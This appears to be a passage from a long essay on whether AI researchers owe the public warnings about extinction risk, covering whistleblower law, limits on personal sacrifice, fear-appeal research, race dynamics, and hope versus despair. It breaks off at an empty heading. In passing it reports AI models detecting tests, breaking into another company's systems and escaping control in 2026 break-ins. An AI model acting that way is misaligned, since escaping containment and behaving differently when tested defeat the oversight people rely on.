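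Suppose an Anthropic employee had posted Coxon's thread and then tried to keep her job. If she worked in pretraining, she probably wouldn't be a covered employee under SB 53. Even if she were, she would have posted on X rather than reported to the attorney general, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The federal bill wouldn't help her either. Another California law stops employers from controlling employees' political activities. It might protect a post calling for regulation, but it is less clear that it would protect a bare statement that AI could kill everyone.

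The EU comes closest to protecting her. Under the Directive, people can go public if they have reported a violation and the authorities haven't dealt with it adequately. They can do so immediately if they reasonably believe that the violation may pose an imminent danger to the public, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it effectively. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable models, so an employee who showed that her company wasn't doing this might qualify, but one who said only that the whole industry was racing towards disaster probably wouldn't.

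Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure on similar grounds, including a reasonable belief that official channels would be futile. In De George's theory, by contrast, people who expect going public to fail have no duty to do it. The two rules are compatible, since a researcher can expect regulators to ignore her and still hope that voters will listen.

Legislators have a decent reason to favour reports to officials, who can check a claim in confidence. A public post might reveal trade secrets or a security weakness. But that doesn't justify leaving general warnings unprotected, because they contain no secrets.

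Even employees whose reports are legally protected can lose money. California's labour commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although an employee can also sue for damages. The federal bill would give successful claimants double back pay, but Gitau and colleagues warn that courts might not count unvested equity as back pay. That would leave a serious gap in compensation for an engineer who gets half her pay in shares.

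### When the price is too high

Boot asks whether, given how harshly organisations treat whistleblowers, we should regard whistleblowing as supererogatory. The argument for saying yes is short:

1. People have no duty to make very large sacrifices for others.
2. Whistleblowing often requires a very large sacrifice.
3. So people often have no duty to blow the whistle.

Premise 2 is plausible for someone who would lose her career and her right to stay in the country, but it is false for a researcher who could sign a statement her chief executive has already signed. So the argument excuses some researchers from some warnings, but not the profession as a whole.

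Premise 1 needs an exception for people who helped create the danger. The plumber who cracked the gas pipe should accept a larger loss than a passer-by, including the loss of his job. Losing money is also a weaker excuse for silence if the money was wrongly earned, like a getaway driver's share of the loot. If building ever more capable models is wrong, a researcher's fear of losing company shares she earned by building them is a poor excuse. It is a better excuse if she earned the shares by trying to make the models safe, or if her family now depends on them.

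A low chance of success makes the excuse stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that people must give up as much as $100,000 for each life they can expect to save. Then:

- someone certain to save one life must do it even if it costs her $50,000
- someone with a 10% chance of saving one life must try if it costs her $5,000, because her limit is now $10,000
- someone with a 10% chance of saving one life need not try if it costs her $50,000

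So a low chance of success and a large sacrifice can together excuse someone from an act when neither would alone. But the excuse covers only that act, and the person with a 10% chance still has to do whatever she can for less than $10,000.

The rule gives strange results when the stakes are as large as extinction. In the earlier invented example, an average warning saved 96,000 lives in expectation, which would put the limit at $9.6 billion, so a researcher could be required to give up all her savings. If the effect were 10,000 times smaller, the limit would be about $960,000, and she would have to give up a year's pay but not Kokotajlo's $2 million. Her duty would then depend almost entirely on the size of the effect, which nobody knows.

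It seems better to cap the sacrifice a researcher can be required to make, so that no one has to ruin herself for a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, however large. We would probably expect her to give up her savings if this were certain to save 96,000 people, but then she would know what her sacrifice was for. Here she is almost sure to lose everything and change nothing, and her estimate of the chance of success would rest on guesses about politics, when a reasonable colleague could put that chance at zero. With a cap, she would still have to give warnings that require little sacrifice, but Kokotajlo's refusal was probably more than he owed, at least if the only reason for it was to prevent a catastrophe.

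If a researcher's duty to warn rests on what she built or on the public's right to know, it depends less on whether the warning is likely to prevent harm, but what she would lose by speaking out still matters. For example, a doctor who owes a dying patient the truth doesn't have to tell him if a gunman has threatened to kill her for it.

### Who should make it bearable

In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue that people who hold positions in an organisation have powers for particular purposes and owe one another an account of how they use them. If someone uses those powers for other purposes, colleagues who know about it have a duty to help put things right. Reporting it is part of their job, not an act of heroism, and the organisation has to give them safe ways to do it. If speaking up ruins people, Ceva and Bocchiola hold that the organisation has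 failed in its duty and should change.

This view avoids the absurd result that companies could abolish their employees' duty to warn by punishing those who fulfilled it. If a large enough personal loss cancelled the duty, OpenAI could have released its staff from it by threatening to take their equity, and a company with something terrible to hide could do the same by threatening to take more.

However, a threat can excuse the person who gives in to it without making the outcome acceptable. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint is not to blame for the theft, and the robber is. Likewise, an employee who signed OpenAI's agreement to protect her family may have been blameless, while the company wronged both her and the public. Ceva and Bocchiola are right about who should fix the problem, but until someone does, employees who would lose a great deal by speaking out still have a good excuse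 for staying silent.

Their theory is also an imperfect fit for public warnings about AI. It concerns people who misuse their positions, whereas a pretraining researcher who makes models more capable is doing what the company hired her to do. One could reply that a company whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity departs from that mission by risking everyone's lives. Even then, the duty would be to restore accountability inside the organisation, which might not require telling the public anything. Hinton, who no longer holds a position at any AI company, would have no such duty.

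The theory is most useful for showing how the two sides' duties are connected. Many former OpenAI employees lost a good excuse for silence when the company gave up its exit agreements, and others would lose theirs if Congress protected public warnings.

### Whether the rich and famous owe more

Hinton was 75 when he left Google, which had bought his small company for $44 million ten years earlier. Bengio is a university professor in Montreal, so no AI company can fire him. Both could warn the public at little financial risk, and journalists would report what they said. They therefore have a stronger duty to speak out than an unknown engineer with a mortgage and a work visa.

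Everyone has to do what they can without unreasonable sacrifice, so this demand doesn't single out successful people. Warning the public is still painful for the two men, because they have to say that their life's work may be a disaster. Bengio told the BBC in 2023 that he felt "lost". But that pain is hardly a reason to keep quiet, and neither man has treated it as one.

Fame also makes mistakes more harmful, since millions of people may believe a careless remark by a Nobel laureate. And someone who has already given a hundred interviews adds little by giving another. A rich pioneer in that position might do more good by paying a junior researcher's legal bills, so that she can afford to say publicly what she knows.

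## When a warning does harm

Warnings can also hurt people other than the person who gives them. Critics say that public warnings about AI frighten people needlessly, distract them from harms AI is already causing, advertise the technology and reduce the public's trust in scientists. If a researcher thinks her warning has almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe, even a modest harm could outweigh the warning's expected benefit.

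The earlier rule for deciding when to warn included the harm of a false alarm, which arises only if the danger isn't real. But some of the alleged harms of warning would occur even if the danger is real. For instance, a warning that started a race between governments to build superintelligence would do the most damage if superintelligence were uncontrollable.

### Fear without a remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages only sometimes work. According to the model, people who hear about a danger first judge how bad it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether anything would remove the danger and whether they could do it. A smoker who thinks that quitting would protect him and that he can do it will try to quit.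 A smoker who doubts he can quit because he has failed five times may try to reduce his fear instead, by avoiding the warning or deciding that doctors exaggerate.

Coxon's thread seems likely to provoke the second reaction, because most readers can't do much about superintelligence by themselves. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) links to an interview in which he said "prepping", or stocking up for a disaster, wouldn't help.

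The largest test of such theories is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 248 samples with about 27,000 participants in total. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the frightening message would be more persuaded than a random person in the comparison group about 58% of the time.

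The messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action would help or that they could manage it. In one of the pooled experiments, by Wong and Cappella, frightening messages about smoking had almost no effect on smokers' intentions without such assurance (−0.01 standard deviations) and a large effect with it (0.81). But across all the studies, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no evidence that messages without a remedy made things worse, or that very frightening messages worked less well than moderately frightening ones.

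This is fairly encouraging for people who warn, but other researchers are less convinced. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which opponents argue that fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and seldom work. Changing people's minds is also easier than changing their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a frightening message made no difference to how many people had a tetanus jab.

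A tetanus jab protects the person who gets it, but nobody can protect himself from superintelligence on his own. Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person's efforts against it also achieve little unless many others join in.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" account of the consequences of climate change. A control group read a literary passage instead. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about cutting emissions. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page a participant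 finished.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the others. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. The message also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change, though not on average across all participants.

The tree result is weaker evidence of despair than it looks. The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may just have lost patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the exercises increased tree planting, but the gloomy message did not. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile, but they can't separate this from the other explanations.

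Coxon's thread took a few minutes to read and a second to share, so we can infer little from its huge audience about how many people would do anything harder. But he mostly needs political support from the public, and in the climate study gloom did not reduce such support on average. In a linked study, behavioural scientists tried to predict the results for Americans. Their predictions about tree planting were no better than a simple rule that nothing would have any effect, so an AI researcher who feels sure that her warning will make people give up should probably be less sure.

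### Experiments on messages about AI

Experiments on AI messages are smaller, and most measure opinions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) reported a test of different message themes on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This suggests that talk of extinction is a poor way to get people to act, but it doesn't show that such talk does harm. The test also predates the break-ins of summer 2026, which gave the public a concrete example of AI models escaping control.

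An earlier experiment with 1,200 Americans fits Witte's model well. A fearful message about AI raised their sense of the risk most, but a hopeful one raised their support for regulation more, partly by persuading them that regulation could work. The fearful message was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause in AI development.

In March 2026, people at Harvard attended a talk, a debate and a Q&A about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers 89 of them gave before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described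 experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

The audience chose to come, there was no control group, and nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. But if newcomers are this easy to sway, warnings have the most influence on the people least able to check them. A researcher therefore needs to be more careful when talking to the public than when talking to her colleagues, who will argue back.

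### Distraction from present harms

AI already does damage. Companies use biased systems to make decisions about people, and men use image generators to make fake pornography of women they know. The *Nature* editorial that Price disputes said people should discuss present risks like these instead of doomsday. Critics such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also think that talk of extinction suits AI companies, because they would rather discuss a hypothetical future than answer for what their products do now.

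Experiments can test the claim about distraction, at least for individuals. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

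The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people care less about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hints at distraction, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

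So individuals seem able to worry about both, at least in the few minutes after reading some headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and the agendas of institutions. The criticism is stronger when applied to these, because a parliamentary committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to superintelligence has none left for deepfakes.

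Whether the two causes compete also depends on what people ask for. Rules requiring companies to test their models and report accidents would help with both, but money for alignment research could come out of a budget for studying discrimination. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics have to show that warnings about extinction cause people to neglect present harms, and that they haven't done so. Present harms can go unregulated because companies lobby against rules, whether or not anyone talks about extinction.

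Huang agrees with these critics on little else, but he also worries about distraction. He told CBS News that existing laws on liability and unauthorised access should come first, and that "doomsday" talk shouldn't excuse companies from following them. This complaint would be fair if anyone who warned had asked for companies to be excused. He also thinks new rules are unnecessary, but applying existing laws doesn't prevent anyone from adding new ones.

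### Advertising the product

An investor who hears that AI could overpower humanity might conclude that it is worth owning. Coxon's thread could encourage that conclusion. In it, he predicts superhuman systems that can hack anything and revolutionise any field overnight, according to *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Dalmacija Danas article that prints much of the thread in Croatian.

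Huang accuses AI leaders who talk about doomsday of having ulterior motives (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Coxon denied in the thread that the fear was a marketing trick, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But a warning can raise a company's share price even if it is sincere.

The evidence that warnings attract investment in AI is weak. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation of why investment and talk of extinction grew together, which is that ChatGPT drew interest and investment to generative AI, and this made people worry more about the existential risks of faster development. Nvidia was worth $5.3 trillion by September 2026, so investors probably did not need a 27-year-old's resignation to convince them that AI was powerful. They could equally be put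 off by news that staff think their company can't handle what it is building.

### Starting a race

The most famous warning from scientists about a new technology helped to start a bomb programme. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would use newly discovered nuclear fission to build a weapon, so he asked colleagues abroad to keep their results secret. A French group published anyway, and that April two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army that nuclear explosives might be possible.

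Szilard then persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. It warned that "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. It advised the government to secure uranium and speed up experiments, and Roosevelt set up a committee. Six years later the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs. Germany, it turned out, had never come close to building one. Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail.

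The letter did less than people sometimes blame it for. The committee began with a grant of only $6,000 and moved slowly. The American programme became serious after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and it might well have happened without Einstein. The letter was also private, and Szilard and Einstein got roughly what they asked for. They recommended faster research because they thought the danger was that Germany would get the bomb first.

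A warning that rivals may build powerful AI first is the kind most likely to start a race, because it is a reason to hurry. Most AI researchers who warn about extinction mean instead that nobody can control such a system, whoever builds it, which is a reason to stop. But a general or a president may believe that the system would be powerful and dismiss the claim that it can't be controlled, especially if his own engineers tell him that they can manage it.

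Something like this seems to have happened with AI companies. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book warning about AI, and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following May, Sam Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic.

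In 2023 Altman gave some of the credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades. He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have said this partly to tease Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut OpenAI down. Google would have pursued AI without these warnings, and other rivals would probably have appeared once the technology worked. But people who took the danger seriously helped found at least two of the companies now racing, and this is the best evidence that warnings about AI have done harm.

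The 2010 case is weaker evidence against warning people now. Hardly any investors took artificial general intelligence seriously then, so the claim that it could transform the world was new to them. By 2026 they had all heard it. President Trump has responded to calls for a slowdown by warning that it would help China, according to CBS News, but he already favoured going faster. Governments would learn little from another warning about AI's power, but they might learn something unwelcome if someone inside a company confirmed that nobody can yet control superintelligence.

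A specific disclosure can be dangerous. If an employee announced that her company had found a way to automate all of its research, rivals would learn that this was possible and perhaps which approaches to try. She would do better to tell a regulator instead of the public.

### Crying wolf

False alarms can lead to deaths. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Presumably people who had sheltered for nothing were slower to shelter again.

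Warnings about AI are especially prone to this problem. Suppose that researchers put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% and are exactly right. There is still a 90% chance that the decade will pass without extinction and people will remember them as cranks. Huang already calls the record of AI doomers "horrible" in Scribner (2026), *Enough predictions*. Forecasts of extinction are bound to have a bad record in one respect, because nobody would survive to see one come true.

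That excuse covers only forecasts of extinction. Researchers have also made many smaller predictions that people can check. Some correctly predicted that models would learn to recognise tests, or that they would break out of the systems meant to contain them. Others wrongly predicted runaway self-improvement within months. If a researcher's smaller predictions keep failing, listeners have good reason to discount her larger ones.

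Huang is partly right that such forecasts aren't scientific. Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his own 10% to 20% were a "wild guess", as Scribner notes. But Huang made a much more confident forecast when he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. If nobody has enough evidence to calculate the risk, he can't support that figure either. According to Dina (2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*), he had said weeks earlier that AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

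Scientists also worry that they will lose the public's trust if they go beyond describing a danger and say what to do about it. In a 2017 experiment, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six posts by a fictional climate scientist. Some posts only reported a finding, and others called for action. The scientist lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations, and not when he urged action on climate change in general or even limits on emissions from coal plants.

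Taking sides in an election is riskier. Floyd Zhang (2023) told some participants in an experiment that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less, asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines and lost some trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters hardly changed their minds.

These experiments suggest that an AI researcher can call for a slowdown without losing much credibility, as long as people don't see her as partisan. In September 2026, the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were both alarmed about AI, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But if one party adopts the issue, the same call may start to sound like campaigning.

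### The dispute over Coxon's thread

Coxon's critics raised several of these objections at once. Forlini complained that his thread was vague and left people anxious. Coxon didn't identify a project that someone could shut down, share emails showing that managers had ignored a danger, or suggest a law. When a friend who reports on the arts asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", she found no answer in the thread. The journalist Taylor Lorenz predicted that such generalities would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon hadn't revealed anything non-public about the practices that worried him.

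It is partly unfair to say he offered no remedy, since he mentioned agreements between companies and a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities in the thread. But those are steps for companies and governments, and he appealed directly to other researchers. An arts reporter could reasonably finish the thread without knowing that she had any part to play, although other people on social media soon suggested calling legislators.

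The demand for proof conflates two of his claims. The first was that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks confirmed this, and their word is better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe than a screenshot would be. The second was that neither company was acting responsibly. That doesn't follow from his colleagues sharing his fears, and he gave the public little to judge it by.

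Internal emails might have helped, but publishing them could have exposed him to a lawsuit. He could have been more specific without them. His remark to Axios about models detecting tests, for example, would have been more useful in the thread than another sentence about gambling with our lives.

Forlini acknowledges that by giving so few details, Coxon may have made it easier for other researchers to speak without feeling that they had to prove a case. She thinks this would be worthwhile and rejects the view that he did more harm than good. The drawback is that a hundred vague statements give the public a strong impression of agreement but not much more evidence than one does.

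Lichtenberg raises a related worry about the size of the audience. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones. Coxon's thread reached many times more people than Leike's similar post in 2024, partly because Americans had since turned against data centres, but the larger audience doesn't make the thread more likely to be true.

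Huang objected that scaring people is irresponsible. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that alarmists might put young people off going to college by making them expect AI to take the jobs they were training for. That harm is possible, but it comes from forecasts about employment, and Huang gave no evidence that warnings about extinction have the same effect. Whether frightening people is irresponsible depends on whether the danger is real and whether the fear is in proportion to it.

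### What a warning should contain

Most of these harms depend on how a researcher words her warning. She can reduce them by telling people what she knows, how sure she is and what they can do.

A researcher should begin a warning with what she or others have observed, and keep it separate from what she predicts. "OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test" is a fact a hostile reader can check. "A more capable model could escape for good" is an inference from it. If she doesn't distinguish them, readers who reject the inference may reject the fact too, and those who accept the fact may think it proves the inference.

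If she gives a probability, she should say what it is conditional on, that it is her own judgement, and that some of her colleagues would put it near zero. She should avoid naming a year unless she has a real reason to, because people will remember the year and forget that she only said it could happen. Where possible, she should also name something she expects to see in the next year or two if she is right, so that people can check her judgement without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens.

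The hardest part for a researcher who expects to fail is telling people what they can do. Frightening messages work best when they reassure people that acting will help, and she can't honestly promise that. But the reassurance in Witte's model has two parts, and she can often give both. She can say that a coordinated slowdown would greatly reduce the risk, if she thinks so, and that anyone can ask their representative to support one. She doubts that enough people will, and she should admit this if she is asked or gives an overall estimate of the risk. Only a researcher who thinks nobody could prevent the catastrophe has no remedy to offer, and her case for speaking has to rest on people's right to know.

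To avoid encouraging a race to build superintelligence, a researcher should say more about why nobody can control it than about what it could do for its owner. She should say plainly that winning the race would not make the winner safe. If technical details would help a rival, she should report them to the authorities rather than publish them.

A president may take even a carefully worded warning about superintelligence as a reason to build it first. If a researcher has good grounds to think her warning is more likely to speed up the race than slow it, she has a strong reason not to post it on X, though she can still tell legislators in private. But if her only worry is that the warning would be vague, alarming or easy to mock, she should write a better one.

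## Acting without expecting to succeed

Writing a good warning takes effort, but in one sense that effort can easily be rational even if the researcher expects people to ignore her. Someone competing with 200 others for a job expects a rejection, but should still apply if the job is good enough and the form is short. The expected-value argument supports warning the public for the same reason. A job application takes only an afternoon, however, whereas a researcher might warn people for years while believing that she will probably fail. It is less clear what could keep her going, and whether she would have to fool herself about her chances.

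### Expecting, hoping, resolving and despairing

Four attitudes are easy to confuse here:

- Someone *expects* an outcome if she thinks it is more likely than not.
- She *hopes* for it if she wants it and thinks it is possible but not certain. This is roughly the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017).
- She *resolves* to do something if she decides to do it and to stick to that decision when she is tempted to give up.
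- She *despairs* of an outcome if she wants it but has lost hope of it, usually because she now thinks it is impossible or extremely unlikely. Despair typically weakens her will to try.

A researcher can hope for a slowdown without expecting one. Nearly all philosophers who have written about hope accept that people can hope for extremely improbable things.

The standard account of hope is incomplete, because two people can want the same thing and agree on its chances, yet one hopes while the other despairs. In *How We Hope*, Adrienne Martin (2013) imagines two patients with advanced cancer, Alan and Bess, who have run out of standard treatments and join a trial of a new drug. Both badly want a cure and know the drug has a 1% chance of helping them. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for the 1% chance that the drug would help her.

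Martin thinks that hoping involves two further steps. Bess regards a 1% chance as good enough to permit hopeful activities, such as making plans and imagining her recovery. She then treats her wish to recover as a reason for doing them. It would be irrational for her to believe the chance was 20%, because that would contradict the evidence. But how she responds to a 1% chance depends on her other aims. Stonestreet, in a review of *How We Hope*, suggests that Bess might defend her optimism as the only way she can hold herself together.

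A researcher who thinks her warning has a 1% chance of helping could resemble either patient. She might publish it mainly because people have a right to know, or because of the 1% chance that it will help. She does not have to exaggerate her chances in either case.

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a hopeful person acts as if the outcome had a good chance of happening. Martin objects that hopeful people usually accept the real odds and think them good enough to justify trying. Pettit's kind of hope is riskier, because a researcher who acts as if her warning will probably start a mass movement may spend all her savings on a campaign she would never have begun at the real odds.

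Martin's account makes hope sound very deliberate, but Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale point out that people sometimes hope for things while believing that their hope is unjustified. A researcher who is convinced that nobody important will read her post may still hope that a senator will share it.

### Resolving against the evidence

Suppose a researcher has decided four times to publish a warning, lost her nerve each time, and now resolves again to publish it. Her resolution seems insincere if she believes that she will probably back out again, but she seems to be ignoring the evidence if she believes that she will go through with it. Berislav Marušić discusses this kind of problem in *Evidence and Agency* (2015).

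Marušić thinks she can be both sincere and rational, because whether she publishes is up to her. In *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview with Marshall, he gives the example of a marathon that allots places by lottery. A runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and, if he gets one, an 80% chance of running the race. The runner can't decide to win the lottery, so he has to treat that chance as a forecast. But, injuries aside, he can decide to keep training and running. He should ask whether the marathon is worth the effort, and use his poor record as evidence of how hard it will be.

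*Agency and Evidence*, by Marušić and John Schwenkler, argues that beliefs about what is up to us are meant to bring about what they represent, not to reflect something independent of them. Someone who only predicts her own choices is close to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, in which people deny their own freedom.

This helps a researcher resolve to speak, but it doesn't entitle her to believe she will succeed. Marušić thinks that promising one's partner to *try* to be faithful sounds insincere, because being faithful depends only on one's own choices. Promising to try makes more sense when outside events might interfere. So a researcher can promise to publish her warning, but she can only promise to try to prevent a catastrophe.

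His view also makes "it's happening anyway" a worse excuse for a chief executive than for an engineer. If the head of an AI company says that his company will keep racing, he is predicting his own decision, when he is only entitled to predict what his rivals will do.

However, people sometimes need to predict their own behaviour. A gambler who has broken seven of his last ten resolutions to quit would be wise to ask his casino to ban him. Marušić can say that a ban would make quitting easier, but a gambler who is proud of his willpower might refuse it for that reason. The best argument for the ban is that he will probably relapse without it. A researcher who has backed out four times should take her record just as seriously, perhaps by telling a journalist to expect her statement on Friday.

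### McKinnon's argument against despair

Losing one's nerve is different from deciding that there is no point. In *Climate Change* (2014), Catriona McKinnon considers people who care about the climate but won't cut their own emissions because they think it would make no difference. Her argument is roughly:

1. These people believe either that nothing they could do would make a difference, or that they are unable to do the things that would.
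2. When people call an aim impossible, they often mean only that it is extremely unlikely.
3. Some individual emissions do make a difference, so anyone's might.
4. Being unable to bring oneself to do something is not the same as being unable to do it.
5. So neither belief justifies giving up.

Step 2 is important because a very unlikely aim might be worth pursuing if enough is at stake, whereas an impossible one gives people nothing to weigh up. Someone who moves from "governments almost certainly won't act" to "governments can't act" has skipped weighing the small chance of success against the stakes. But McKinnon counts extreme pessimism as a form of despair, and she accepts that people are sometimes better off abandoning very unlikely aims, so step 2 doesn't show that anyone should carry on.

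For step 3, she borrows an example from Shelly Kagan. A torture machine has 1,000 switches, each of which increases the current by an amount seemingly too small for the victim to notice. With no switches on, he feels nothing, and with all of them on, he is in agony. Kagan argues that at least one switch must make a noticeable difference, because if someone asked the victim after each flip whether he was in pain, his answer would have to change at some point. McKinnon concludes that at least one person's emissions must have made climate change perceptibly worse, and that nobody can be sure it wasn't theirs.

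McKinnon's argument establishes less than she needs. Perhaps my emissions could make the difference, but if the chance is one in a trillion, I have only a tiny reason to cut them. The argument is even weaker for warnings about AI. Everyone she is addressing agrees that emissions together warm the climate, but a pessimistic researcher might not agree that even 1,000 warnings would have any effect.

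Step 4 is more useful. McKinnon uses David Estlund's definition of ability, under which a person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. Estlund imagines people queuing to ask whether their selfishness excuses them from being less selfish. It doesn't excuse the first person, and it still wouldn't if everyone on Earth were behind him with the same question. A researcher who can't face publishing her warning is still able to publish it, and so are her colleagues, even if all of them are equally reluctant.

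McKinnon says that anyone who hopes to stop climate change single-handedly *should* despair of doing so. Similarly, a researcher should despair of ending the AI race by herself, but that is no reason to despair of contributing to that goal.

McKinnon also thinks hope is worth having because despair can be self-fulfilling. Someone who has to jump a crevasse is more likely to make it if she believes she can. That seems right when success depends on the person's own physical ability. But a researcher's confidence won't widen the set of policies a president will consider, though it might help her finish writing and sound more convincing.

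*In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* disputes the view, shared by McKinnon and many other philosophers, that despair is a mistake. Other defenders of despair argue that it can help people take in how bad things are, make them stop and reflect, and show others that they are serious. These benefits are compatible with McKinnon's main point, because someone can despair for a month, learn something from it, and then go back to work.

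### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced in a post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment research organisation he had co-founded, had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. Doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", which gave people little motivation. He therefore suggested that people who shared his view aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

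By dignity he didn't mean accepting death calmly. He measured it by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Taking the logarithm of the odds to base 2 gives a scale on which each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit:

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 |
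| 2% | 1 to 49 | −5.6 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 2 to 1 | 1 |

Going from 1% to 2% therefore earns about as much dignity as going from 50% to 67%. This gives a pessimist something she can make progress on. People who disagree about the overall danger can also agree about a particular project, because someone who starts at 1% and someone who starts at 50% can both think it would double the odds.

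But bits of dignity are not equally valuable in lives. With 8 billion people alive, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% saves 80 million in expectation, while raising it from 50% to 67% saves about 1.3 billion. This matters when a researcher is unsure how bad things are. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity's chance of survival is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is 50%. Project A would double the odds only in the first case, and project B only in the second. A looks better in bits, since it gains 0.8 on average and B gains 0.2. But her overall estimate of the chance of survival is 10.8%, which A would raise to 11.6% and B to 14.1%, so she should choose B. Log odds are useful for staying motivated, but choosing projects by their average gain in log odds can favor the one that saves fewer lives in expectation.

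Much of the post is about what desperate people should refuse to do. Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a clever scheme will work on the grounds that we are all dead anyway if it can't. He said that people rarely make only one such assumption, and that someone who makes five, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.03% chance of existing. He thought that if humanity survived, it would probably be because something went unexpectedly well and people who had stayed realistic were ready to take advantage of it.

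He also rejected lying to keep people calm or to raise money. If good people lied, nobody could rely on what they said, and they couldn't coordinate if a real chance appeared. He didn't want anyone to run through the streets wailing either, because people would then associate the danger with those who can't control themselves. But he thought pessimists should talk openly, even though some listeners might do something foolish, because his years of trying not to panic people hadn't particularly helped.

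The last question in the post is whether it is all an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answered, before telling readers to work out for themselves what was true. He and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, approved a comment explaining that only the title and this last answer were jokes. Yudkowsky really was that pessimistic, though MIRI did not require its staff to agree with him. In a survey the year before, the five MIRI researchers who replied estimated the probability of doom at between 66% and 98%.

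### What his critics said

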